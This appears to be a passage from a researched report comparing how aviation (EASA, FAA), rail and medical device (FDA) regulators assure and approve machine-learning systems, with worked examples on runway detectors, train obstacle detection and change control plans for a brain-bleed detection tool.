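NPA 2025-07 also does not add its requirements to the rules for particular kinds of aviation. EASA left that for a second proposal. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the project, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, including those on aircraft design, air traffic control and drone operations. Until EASA amends the rules, the maker of a garden-checking camera can see what general evidence EASA wants but not how that evidence will fit into an application to fly the drone.

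Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that the consultation would last three months and that the second proposal would follow in 2026. But comments closed in March, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. As of 10 September, EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that human operators must remain the only decision-makers. It warned against any framework that could appear to give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. The association is therefore objecting to all of Level 2, where the system makes some decisions automatically. It also considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they process their inputs.

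Taken literally, this second condition would rule out most neural networks, because learning assurance is meant for approving components whose workings engineers can't fully trace. The association's case is strongest when the pilot has no other way to check. A pilot can compare the runway display with the view through the windscreen on a clear day, but may have to trust the display in haze. An explanation on the screen would then be little help if it came from the same network that made the error.

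Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the group that helped to develop the proposal included the FAA, Amazon, Boeing, Thales and the training company CAE. Aviation regulators often draw on industry expertise in this way, but these companies may later have to meet the requirements they helped to write.

### Higher autonomy and language models

Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper, published on 3 June 2026, adds Level 3 and two more families of technique (EASA, 2026). One is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, from rewards for good results. The other is symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of facts and rules. Interest in symbolic AI partly reflects the difficulty of certifying neural networks. EASA had noted in Issue 02 that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some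 applicants back towards symbolic AI. Comments on Issue 03 were due by 12 August, and the document remains guidance.

At Level 3, the person who would have supervised the system may be far away or absent. Mefby describes two replacements. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert, so safety depends on the system detecting its own problems. Under delegated oversight, an independent system does the supervising. It resembles the independent safety monitor that EASA allows for some drones, but its task is harder. A simple device can detect whether a drone has crossed a boundary, but judging whether a landing still looks sensible takes something closer to a pilot's understanding. If the overseer is itself a neural network, the applicant must assure two trained systems.

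If an applicant can show that an AI system makes flying safer overall, Issue 03 would also allow the system's required assurance level to drop by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a runway display that occasionally fails may still prevent more accidents than it causes, and conventional certification considers only the failures. But the benefit is hard to show before the system has been in service. EASA would let applicants collect evidence through shadow operations, in which the system runs on real flights. If pilots don't see its output during these trials, however, the data will be of little use in judging whether they would come to rely on it too much.

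Issue 03 partly covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. EASA classes large language models as hybrid AI, which combines techniques. According to mefby, EASA would allow ready-made models under strict limits on criticality and after careful performance tests. Issue 03 excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do almost any task, because no one can currently certify it.

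The limits make sense given the steps a runway detector has to go through. A company that buys a language model did not choose its training data and usually can't inspect them. It can't easily show that the data didn't include its test questions, and an ODD that covers anything a pilot might type is poorly defined. The company can still test the model on one narrow task, but it lacks most of the evidence from the first V.

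Language models may enter aviation more easily through office work. EASA's conference paper proposes that a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, an organisation that relies on the output should qualify the tool to a degree that matches the risk. An engineer could then use an unqualified language model to draft a maintenance instruction if they compared every line with the manual, but not if they only skimmed the draft.

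Halldale quotes Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a flight school, as saying that EASA expects no Level 2 or 3A approvals before 2035 and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050. These dates are for regulatory approval, which could come long after the technology is able to do the work.

### The FAA's roadmap and the industry standard

The FAA's 2024 roadmap is much less detailed than EASA's papers. It sets out principles and plans, but it does not list the evidence applicants would need to produce, and it imposes no new requirements. The FAA intends to work within the existing certification system, begin with lower-risk uses and extend its methods as it gains experience. The roadmap also distinguishes making AI safe from using AI to improve safety.

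EASA's Level 2B has a human and an AI system collaborating towards a shared goal, whereas one of the FAA's principles is to avoid personifying AI, because responsibility belongs to the people who design and operate it. The FAA's language makes it clearer who is responsible for a failure. EASA's levels are more useful for working out what the pilot is supposed to do, which the FAA's distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI doesn't cover.

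Both authorities expect industry to supply much of the technical method. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have a joint working group developing a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. It is meant to work alongside existing aviation software and hardware standards, and its first version is aimed at models that finish training before they enter service. If the authorities accept it, a company could follow one process for both European and American approval instead of negotiating its methods for each project.

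The working group dates from 2019, but Issue 02 described its standard as still in preparation in March 2024. In November 2025, Waller's presentation listed the working group among EASA's partners but did not list a finished standard, which suggests that applicants still could not rely on one.

### Why the authorities start with frozen models

EASA, the FAA and the working group all begin with frozen models, whose weights do not change in service. If the runway detector adjusted its weights after every landing, there would be no fixed version to test, and nobody would have checked the new images for coverage or correct labels. The detectors in a fleet would also come to differ, because an aircraft based in Norway and another in Spain would learn from different runways. An investigator who examined one detector after an accident might then learn little about the rest.

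EASA's proposal lets makers use experience from service, but only for offline learning. Halldale reports that updates would go through a controlled and documented change process, while organisations monitor the approved version for declining performance. This process delays improvements. If pilots report that the detector fails when runway markings are worn, the maker has to collect and label new images, retrain the network and repeat the tests before any aircraft gets the update. In the meantime, the maker can narrow the ODD and tell pilots not to use the guidance on those runways.

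## How has rail regulation dealt with driverless trains and machine learning?

The French city of Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983. Its trains used no machine learning because the designers kept people and objects off the track, so the trains never had to recognise them. That is impossible on an open main line, where a driverless train would have to recognise obstacles, and regulators face much the same problem there as with the depot vehicle and its trained detector.

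### Grades of automation

The rail industry grades automation from 0 to 4 according to what staff still do.

| Grade | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 0 | A driver drives by sight, with no automatic protection |
| 1 | A driver drives, and a protection system brakes the train if it goes too fast or too far |
| 2 | The train drives itself between stations, while a driver in the cab watches the track and can take over |
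| 3 | The train has no driver, but an attendant on board deals with doors and emergencies |
| 4 | The train runs with no staff on board |

The grades measure a train's autonomy, not whether it uses machine learning, so even a grade 1 train may have a trained camera system that helps the driver. The step from grade 2 to grade 3 matters most for safety, because from grade 3 onward nobody in a cab is watching the track.

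### Why metros could do without drivers

A grade 4 metro usually runs in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, and often has platform doors that open only when a train is standing at them. These features keep out most of the obstacles a driver would look for.

The remaining dangers are mainly other trains and excessive speed, and a separate train protection system deals with both. Signalling equipment sends the train the distance it may travel. An onboard computer then calculates the highest speed from which the train could still stop within that distance. For a steady braking rate a and a remaining distance d, that speed is √(2ad). With 200 metres left and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, the limit is 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. With 50 metres left, it is half that. If the train exceeds the limit, the computer applies the brakes, whether a person or a program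 is driving.

The protection system acts as an independent safety monitor. The software that drives the train therefore needs less evidence that it is safe, since most of its mistakes would only make the train late. Britain's rail safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), encourages the European Train Control System partly because its continuous speed supervision removes many of the risks of overspeeding.

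But a protection system enforces only the limits it receives. In 2017, four trains ran along the Cambrian coast in Wales while temporary speed restrictions were not showing as active, according to ORR's *Invitation to Tender (ITT) and Statement of Requirement* (2025), in which the regulator sought outside help with a digital safety strategy. ORR blames poor design, incorrect data or insufficient testing for several software failures of this kind, none of which had yet hurt anyone.

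On 1 June 2019 an unattended train on the Seaside Line in Yokohama, Japan, left the Shin-Sugita terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers about 25 metres away, injuring more than a dozen people. Investigators traced the accident to a broken wire, which stopped the command to change direction from reaching the equipment that controlled the motors. The motors therefore kept the direction in which the train had arrived, while the rest of the system treated the train as ready to leave.

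A driver would probably have braked on feeling the train move the wrong way. The accident was a failure of autonomy, but the system didn't use machine learning, and engineers could prevent a repeat by ordinary means. They could require that the motors get no power without a valid direction signal, then test this by disconnecting the wire.

### What changes on an open main line

A national rail network crosses roads, footpaths and farmland, and trees can fall on the line. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) describes driverless operation on main lines as an unsolved challenge, because the tracks are open to outside disturbance and operators cannot justify the cost of fencing them. A driverless train on these lines therefore has to detect obstacles itself.

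The detector also needs a long range because steel wheels grip steel rails poorly. At an illustrative braking rate of 0.7 metres per second squared, a train needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop from 160 kilometres an hour, and about 550 metres from 100 kilometres an hour. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) compares trains with cars and points out that a train's detector must also work out which track an obstacle is on. Otherwise the train might brake for every worker standing safely beside the line.

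Human drivers often can't see far enough to stop in time either. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) collects the published measurements. In German field experiments, drivers typically noticed a person at 240 metres by day and less than 60 metres by night. Even with an instant reaction, the train in the example could stop within 240 metres only if it was travelling below about 66 kilometres an hour. Accident data from one European region suggest that drivers avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and about 12% across all conditions.

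### What the railway standards require

European engineers rely mainly on three standards. EN 50126 sets out the safety work for a system from first concept to disposal. EN 50129 covers the safety case for electronic signalling systems. EN 50716, published in 2023, covers software. It replaced two earlier standards, EN 50128 for software in control and protection systems and a companion for software on trains.

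The standards use four safety integrity levels and a basic grade below them. At the top level, which train protection usually needs, a function should fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. Like the car industry's ISO 26262, the software standard lists development techniques and recommends them more strongly as the level rises.

These lists help little with a learned detector. The entry for artificial intelligence in EN 50128 concerned software that corrects its own faults, which has almost nothing to do with recognising people in camera images, and the standard did not recommend it at the higher levels. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) found that no available safety standard described how to develop or assure a safety-critical system based on machine learning. EN 50716 came out later that year, but it is still built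 around software that engineers specify. A company can use it for the program that runs a neural network, but not to show that training gave the network the right weights.

### Three ways to accept a risk

EU law also has a general procedure called the Common Safety Method for risk evaluation and assessment, and Britain has its own version. A company that plans a significant change to the railway has to identify the hazards and show that each risk is acceptable, and an independent assessment body checks its work. Tagiew and Balaji explain that an obstacle detector would fall under this method in the EU because it counts as on-board control and signalling equipment.

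The company can show that a risk is acceptable by following a code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or by estimating the risk explicitly. It may use different methods for different hazards.

Following a code of practice is the easiest method where the industry already has a widely recognised one. It would work for the detector's power supply or its connection to the brakes, but no such code covers the trained network. Germany has a preliminary specification, DIN SPEC 91516, which Tagiew and Balaji hope will become a full standard with performance targets.

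An obstacle detector can be assessed by comparison with a reference system, and the obvious reference is the driver it replaces. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, have similar functions and interfaces, and work under similar operational and environmental conditions. Tagiew and Balaji, who work at a research centre attached to the German Federal Railway Authority, argue that a human driver can qualify, although their paper is not an official position. The detector need not copy everything a driver does, because the law requires only similar functions.

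The reported consensus is that an ordinary colour camera is similar enough to a human eye. If the detector uses a different kind of sensor, the company has to show at least equal safety through another reference system or one of the other two methods. Adding a laser scanner might therefore make a manufacturer's legal argument harder, even if it makes the train safer.

Using drivers as the standard requires measuring their performance. German researchers put 25 qualified drivers in one simulator and 18 in another, and asked them to sound the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube. The cubes were 90 or 180 centimetres across and appeared about 800 metres ahead on straight track, at train speeds of 40, 100 or 160 kilometres an hour. The tests produced 711 measurements of reaction time and distance.

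Those figures would be an incomplete target for a detector. The drivers knew that cubes would appear, which probably made them more alert than on an ordinary shift. The cleaned data also omit how often drivers missed a cube, so a detector could match their reaction times and still miss more people than they do.

If drivers avoid only about 12% of collisions, as the accident data suggest, a detector might easily match them on average. But a good average can hide a new kind of failure. A detector that beat drivers at night might still miss a wheelchair user at noon, whom any driver would have seen. A regulator could guard against this by asking for detectors to be compared with drivers on each hazard separately.

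Drivers also judge the risk of hitting the objects they see. *Beyond object identification* (2024), a study of how they do this, distinguishes between detecting an object, recognising it as human, and identifying it as, for example, a worker in a safety vest. These distinctions affect how the train should respond, since the horn may be enough for a worker who has seen the train and is stepping clear, while a small child may require the emergency brake.

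In explicit risk estimation, the company calculates how often the detector would lead to harm. For a technical failure that could directly kill someone, EU rules accept a rate of one in 10 million operating hours. Suppose, for illustration, that a train meets a person on the track once every 1,000 hours at a distance where it could still stop. The detector could then miss no more than one such person in 10,000 (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷). To support that figure with 95% confidence, the company would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss.

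*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, which deals with driverless freight trains, uses redundant detectors to reduce the evidence needed. If two detectors each miss one person in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person only once in 10,000 encounters. The company could then support the one-in-100 rate for each detector with about 300 encounters.

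The result depends heavily on the two detectors failing independently. Both may fail in fog, or make the same mistakes because engineers trained them on similar images. If 5% of each detector's misses have a cause that also makes the other miss, the pair will miss about one person in 1,700, nearly six times too many. The company has to show that the two rarely fail together, which may take far more data than testing each one alone.

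A company also can't make a detector acceptable just by having the train stop whenever there is doubt. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) reports simulations of a train controlled by a learned signal detector. Without additional checks, all the runs were safe, but only because the train kept stopping for nonexistent stop signals and made no progress. The researchers then gave the system a list of known signal positions and had the train stop if the detector found no signal where there should be one. The train could now make progress but could also run past a stop signal that the detector had missed. Between 63% and 83% of these runs were safe, depending on whether and how the researchers also checked individual detections. The detector was an imperfect custom model, so these percentages are weak evidence of how a commercial product would perform.

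### The safe.trAIn safety argument

The German research project safe.trAIn aimed to build a safety argument for a driverless regional train on open track. Part of the work starts from known ways that machine learning fails.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies the approach to one component, a track detector that marks which parts of a camera image show track. Engineers take a known concern, such as inaccurate labels, and explain why it matters for this component. They turn it into a goal and then into checkable requirements. They then choose measurements and countermeasures, and use the results as evidence that they have dealt with the concern.

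The case study examines three concerns that are especially critical for the track detector: inaccurate labels, problems with synthetic data and lack of robustness. To check the labels, a team might require that two annotators mark the same images separately and that their outlines of the rails differ by no more than a few pixels. Simulated rails may look cleaner than real ones, so the team could compare the detector's results on real and simulated versions of the same stretch of line. It could test robustness with altered images, as for the runway detector.

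This gives an assessor something concrete to check, which "detect the track" does not. However, the argument covers only the concerns on its list, and resolving them all would not prove that the detector works in every situation. *Towards a safe MLOps Process* therefore proposes a continuing cycle in which developers collect data, retrain the model, verify it and assess its safety again. A railway that adopted this cycle would have to decide how much of the approval to repeat for each new version.

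### Britain keeps its existing rules

ORR has decided to apply the existing regulatory framework to AI rather than write special rules for it. Its *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026), published on 29 May after ministers asked for one, says the regulator's role is "not to regulate AI itself" and sets out six actions.

| Action | Target |
|---|---|
| Publish a Digital Safety Strategy and a Strategic Risk Chapter on digital systems | July–September 2026 |
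| Update guidance on how existing safety law and the Common Safety Method apply to digital technology, including AI | October–December 2026 |
| Report on the use of AI in authorising trains and infrastructure | January–March 2027 |
| Use AI tools to analyse monitoring data and passenger complaints | July–September 2026 |
| Find out what stops data suppliers from publishing data, and whether anonymised or synthetic data could help | October–December 2026 |
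| Report on whether regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials, or other new methods would help | January–March 2027 |

Only the first two actions deal directly with how a company should manage the safety of AI on the railway. The third is mainly about applicants, assessors and ORR using AI tools to prepare or check evidence, although it sounds as if it concerns trains that contain AI.

ORR's position follows from Britain's main railway safety regulations, known as ROGS, which require companies to control their risks whatever technology they use. ORR's *Impact of ROGS* reports that a 2025 review found the regulations were working well and made 11 recommendations. The review also found that the industry had low awareness of existing standards and guidance on digital technology and AI. Better publicity would raise awareness, but there is no code of practice for a trained obstacle detector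 to publicise.

Some of the missing detail may come from the Rail Safety and Standards Board, which manages Britain's railway industry standards. ORR says the board has researched AI assurance, human factors and how AI interacts with companies' safety management systems. This work can help a company build its argument, but it is ORR that authorises trains for the main line.

ORR's current example of machine learning in rail safety is track inspection. It reports that software analyses video from cameras mounted on trains to find hazards, vegetation and worn track, so fewer workers have to walk the line. A missed defect could still contribute to an accident, but engineers can find it in other inspections, whereas an obstacle detector may have only seconds to spot an obstacle.

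In *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (2026), ORR promised to publish the Digital Safety Strategy and the risk chapter by the end of September. Neither appears to have come out by early December, so their requirements are still unknown. According to ORR's tender for outside help, the strategy was to cover AI in both safety-critical and other uses, call for robust assurance, follow standards including EN 50126, EN 50129 and EN 50716, and address how quickly companies develop digital technology. ORR allowed at most £25,000 and about ten weeks for the work, which suggests a general framework more than detailed technical criteria for neural networks.

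ORR's risk chapter *SRC Command, Control and Signalling* (2025) already has a section on software integrity. ORR says it has also appointed a specialist inspector for digital safety, and that its inspectors have a set of 63 questions on subjects such as risk assessment, suppliers and staff competence. These questions can show whether a company manages its software well, but they do not set a limit on how many people a trained detector may miss. A company that wanted to use one on a British main line would therefore still have to agree the evidence case by case.

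## How do medical device regulators approve a product that will change after approval?

A company that retrains the software in a medical device may need the regulator's permission to release the new version. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining often could. A company that could improve its scan-reading tool every few months would have to submit a new application each time or leave hospitals with an older, less accurate version.

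The FDA can authorise changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). In its original application, the company describes the changes it plans to make and the tests each one must pass. The FDA authorises the plan along with the device, and the company can then make those changes without applying again. Covington's law firm briefing *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the first plans to 2020. Congress wrote them into law in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in 2024. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three-part structure. In the EU, the AI Act covers high-risk systems that keep learning, according to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*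 (2024).

A company can include a plan in any of the FDA's three main types of application. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, and the company has to show directly that they are safe and effective.

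### What a change control plan contains

The first part, the description of modifications, lists a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. It also states how often the company will update the device, whether updates will install automatically or manually, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it, release it and inform users. The third part, the impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

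The FDA is more open to continual learning than EASA, whose proposal for aviation excludes learning in service. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates and for versions that adapt to a particular hospital, though it suggests that companies limit how far such updates can go. Each change must still meet acceptance criteria that the company set beforehand, so a plan suits a device that retrains and tests itself every month better than one that adjusts its weights after every patient.

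A plan can't change what the device is for. The FDA also thinks most changes to the patients or conditions a device covers are too hard to judge in advance, although it may accept a small change, such as naming an additional compatible component. If a company departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can have it seized.

### A worked example: retraining for a new scanner

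Suppose a company sells a tool that flags CT scans showing a possible bleed in the brain, so that a radiologist reads them first. It flags 90% of scans with a bleed (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of clean scans unflagged (its specificity). The tool works with two makes of scanner, and the company wants to retrain it for a third that produces grainier images. The numbers are illustrative, but the case resembles the FDA's hypothetical example of software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays.

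The plan sets a minimum image quality for any new scanner. Three radiologists will decide independently whether each test scan shows a bleed, and the majority view will count as the correct answer. The engineers will have no access to the test scans, which will come from hospitals that supplied no training scans.

The plan also sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance the company may accept. If the margin is 5 percentage points, the company must show with 95% confidence that sensitivity on the new scanner is at least 85%. The retrained tool then goes through three checks.

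| Check | Limit in the plan | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on the new scanner | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval at least 85% | Finds 360 of 400 bleeds; lower end about 87% | Pass |
| Specificity on the new scanner | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval at least 85% | Leaves 540 of 600 clean scans unflagged; lower end about 87% | Pass |
| Sensitivity on the old scanners | Loss of no more than 5 points, with 95% confidence | Finds 356 of 400 bleeds, where the original found 360; loss of 1 point, at most about 3 | Pass |

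Whether the company can release the update depends on both the score and the number of scans. If the company had tested the tool on only 100 bleeds and it had found 90, the lower end of the interval would have been about 83%, and the company could not have released the update.

The third check can miss a decline that affects only some patients. Suppose that, of the 400 bleeds, the new version misses 12 that the original found and finds 8 that the original missed. Overall sensitivity falls by only one percentage point, but the new version is worse for 12 patients, who may all have a similar kind of bleed, such as a very small one. If only 40 of the test scans show small bleeds and the tool finds 36, its true sensitivity for them could be as low as 77%. The company would need a separate limit for small bleeds and many more scans that show them to rule that out.

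The FDA expects companies to compare each update with both the original device and the latest version. Otherwise, three updates that each lowered sensitivity by 5 percentage points could take it from 90% to 75% without breaking any limit. If an update fails for a reason the company can't resolve, the company must record the failure and not release the update.

The FDA does not say how large the margin should be, and its examples use letters in place of numbers. A margin of 5 percentage points would allow the tool to miss 50 more bleeds in every 1,000. Whether that is acceptable is a clinical judgement that depends on how quickly a radiologist would read the unflagged scans anyway.

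The next table applies the FDA's hypothetical cases to the bleed detector.

| Change | New submission? |
|---|---|
| Retraining for the third scanner, with every check passed | No |
| The same retraining, but one radiologist decides the correct answers instead of three | Probably, because the company did not follow its protocol |
| Using MRI scans instead of CT | Yes, because the plan covers only CT scanners |
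| Flagging skull fractures as well as bleeds | Yes, even if the tool finds them equally well |
| Giving results directly to patients | Yes, because this creates risks the plan never considered |

Companies have used such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, and the company checked that it was no worse for subgroups of patients. No patient's data appeared in both the training and test sets.

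### Good practice over a device's whole life

A change control plan covers only planned changes. A device can also start to perform worse while its software stays the same, for example because a hospital starts scanning patients with milder symptoms. The FDA addressed this in its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). *From Bench to Bedside* explains that the draft includes recommendations on risk assessment, data management, validation, and monitoring devices in use to detect such declines.

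The draft is not yet final. The FDA once had it on a second-tier list of priorities, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finishing it had become a top priority for the following 12 months. Until it is final, companies can use the draft to see what the FDA is thinking, but they can't be sure which recommendations will be in the final version.

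Regulators have agreed on the broad principles. In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published ten principles of good machine learning practice, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued its own version in January 2025. Several match the learning assurance used for the runway detector, such as using representative data and keeping training and test sets independent. Others reflect how hospitals work, such as testing the doctor and the software together, since a doctor may ignore a correct warning or rely on a wrong one. Developers should also monitor the model after release and manage the risks of retraining.

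The ten principles set no pass marks, so a company could endorse all of them and still choose a weak test. A change control plan is more demanding because it commits the company to specific tests and limits for a specific product. In 2023, the three regulators added five principles for such plans, including that a plan should be focused and bounded.

### How many devices have plans?

Few companies have used predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share for 2024 alone, at 28 of 168 devices (16.7%).

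These counts are hard to reconcile. The study of 2024 devices found 15 radiology devices with plans that year, but *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found only 34 in total up to April 2026, including 22 cleared in 2025. Adding those 22 to the earlier study's 15 gives 37, which is more than the reported total. The FDA's records may partly explain the mismatch, because its database and its device summaries were inconsistent for 9 of the 34.

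Companies may doubt that a plan will save them time. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that a plan takes substantial work before the first approval. It also warned that the FDA could give inconsistent answers because it advises companies individually. Dabek and colleagues found that companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans, and concluded that other barriers remain unidentified.

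Doctors and patients can see only part of what these plans contain. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that 72% of the public summaries in the Dabek study mentioned all four elements the researchers looked for: the changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would learn of updates. In the radiology study, no public summary described continuous monitoring or the level of drift that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may include both, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a device would not know.

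### Clinical evidence, recalls and adverse events

The bleed detector's update only had to perform about as well as the original, so a plan is no better than the evidence behind the first approval. Siontis and colleagues studied all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024, according to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA had cleared 877 of them through the 510(k) route. About 56% had a reported clinical performance study, and about a quarter were reported to have had none. Only 12 devices had a randomised trial.

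Public summaries often omit the test patients' demographics. Among the summaries for the 168 devices from 2024, 43.5% gave patients' sex and 15.5% gave their race or ethnicity. When a summary leaves out these details, a hospital can't tell from it whether the company tested the device on patients like the hospital's.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found that 60 of 950 authorised devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation. This does not prove that the lack of validation caused the recalls, because publicly traded companies accounted for most of the recalls and the devices may differ in other ways, such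 as how many hospitals use them. A recall can also be a software correction made before anyone was harmed.

Regulators learn even less from adverse event reports. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) found 943 reports for the 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. The other 800 or so probably made serious mistakes more often than the reports suggest. If the bleed detector misses a bleed and the radiologist finds it an hour later, the hospital may blame the delay on a busy night and report nothing. In its guidance on change control plans, the FDA does ask companies how they will track misdiagnoses that don't qualify as adverse events.

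### What a randomised trial adds

A company or health service can learn much more from a randomized trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in Sweden, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and usually the highest-risk ones went to two radiologists and the rest to one.

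The researchers then followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the standard group, and did not raise more false alarms. Interim results had shown that using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. As with the bleed detector, the trial had a non-inferiority margin, which allowed at most a 20% increase in interval cancers. The upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so the result narrowly met the margin. The trial gives good evidence that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, and weaker evidence that it was better.

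A test on stored scans can't show most of this, because no radiologist acts on the software's output and no patient's care changes. But the trial tested one product in one country's screening programme. Many American clinics have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so the saving in workload may not occur there.

Trials are also slow. The women joined in 2021 and 2022, and the full results came out in January 2026. By then, a company could have released several new versions. Under a change control plan, the company could run a trial on one version and then use stored scans to show that each update performs about as well or better. The evidence would get weaker with each update, especially if radiologists responded differently to the new version, but it would start from a measured effect on patients.

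### The dispute over clearance

Critics of the 510(k) route object that a device can reach patients because it resembles an older one, even if nobody has tested either in a prospective study. Lee and colleagues argue that this may let early performance failures through. The law requires a company to compare its new device with the predicate as the FDA authorised it, before any changes under the predicate's change control plan. Without this rule, such plans could have made the problem worse, because a company might have used a predicate that had itself changed several times. A changed version can still become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

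The device industry replies that the existing system is already demanding. AdvaMed's *AI Policy Roadmap* (2025), from a trade association for device makers, describes FDA review as a rigorous assessment that considers data quality, bias and performance in the intended patients. It adds that makers must report adverse events and maintain quality systems after approval. However, the reporting figures suggest that these duties detect few errors of the kind AI devices make.

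*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes a compromise in which only devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm would get extra monitoring, and the general rules would cover the rest. The bleed detector would probably qualify, while software that sharpens an image predictably might not. This seems a sensible use of limited resources, provided someone other than the maker decides which devices are unpredictable.

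Some in the industry want less review. The FDA recently refused a petition to exempt software that helps doctors detect disease on scans from the 510(k) process. The radiology study takes the refusal as confirmation that the FDA prefers to handle updates through change control plans.

### Language models as medical devices in the United States

The FDA has no special rules for language models. It regulates them as it does other software, if their function, such as diagnosing or treating disease, meets the legal definition of a device. According to MedTech Dive, no device on the market in September 2026 used generative AI in a regulated way. Many people nevertheless ask general chatbots about their symptoms.

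In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and stressed that it was neither guidance nor policy. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA has since made draft guidance on generative AI a priority for the coming year.

The paper proposes judging risk on two scales: how independently the software acts, and how much harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that explains what a blood test measures would be low on both, and an agent that changes a patient's insulin dose would be high on both. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed the scales but asked for refinements. Covington notes that the FDA has not said how the scales relate to its existing risk classes or how much evidence each combination would require.

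According to the FDA, whether an agent that plans and carries out tasks with software tools is a medical device depends on what it does. Agents would not get a separate regulatory system, but the FDA asked whether those that are devices need additional evaluation and oversight.

A change control plan is a poor fit for a product built on another company's language model. The maker of the bleed detector decides when to retrain it, but the supplier of a language model may change it without warning. The FDA holds the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product, and asked how contracts or technical controls could help makers detect and respond to such updates. It also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA, which device makers could cite with permission. This would help reviewers only if the supplier chose to file.

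Language models are also harder to test because their answers are free text. Some developers use a second language model to grade these answers, since paying doctors to read thousands of them is expensive. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no validation thresholds for such automated judges. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the device, an update that repeats them could pass. The paper proposes that companies also run an independent clinical evaluation of any update chosen this way.

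*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the FDA also asked about a "competency-based" approach to evaluating products before they reach the market. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products. The discussion paper leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

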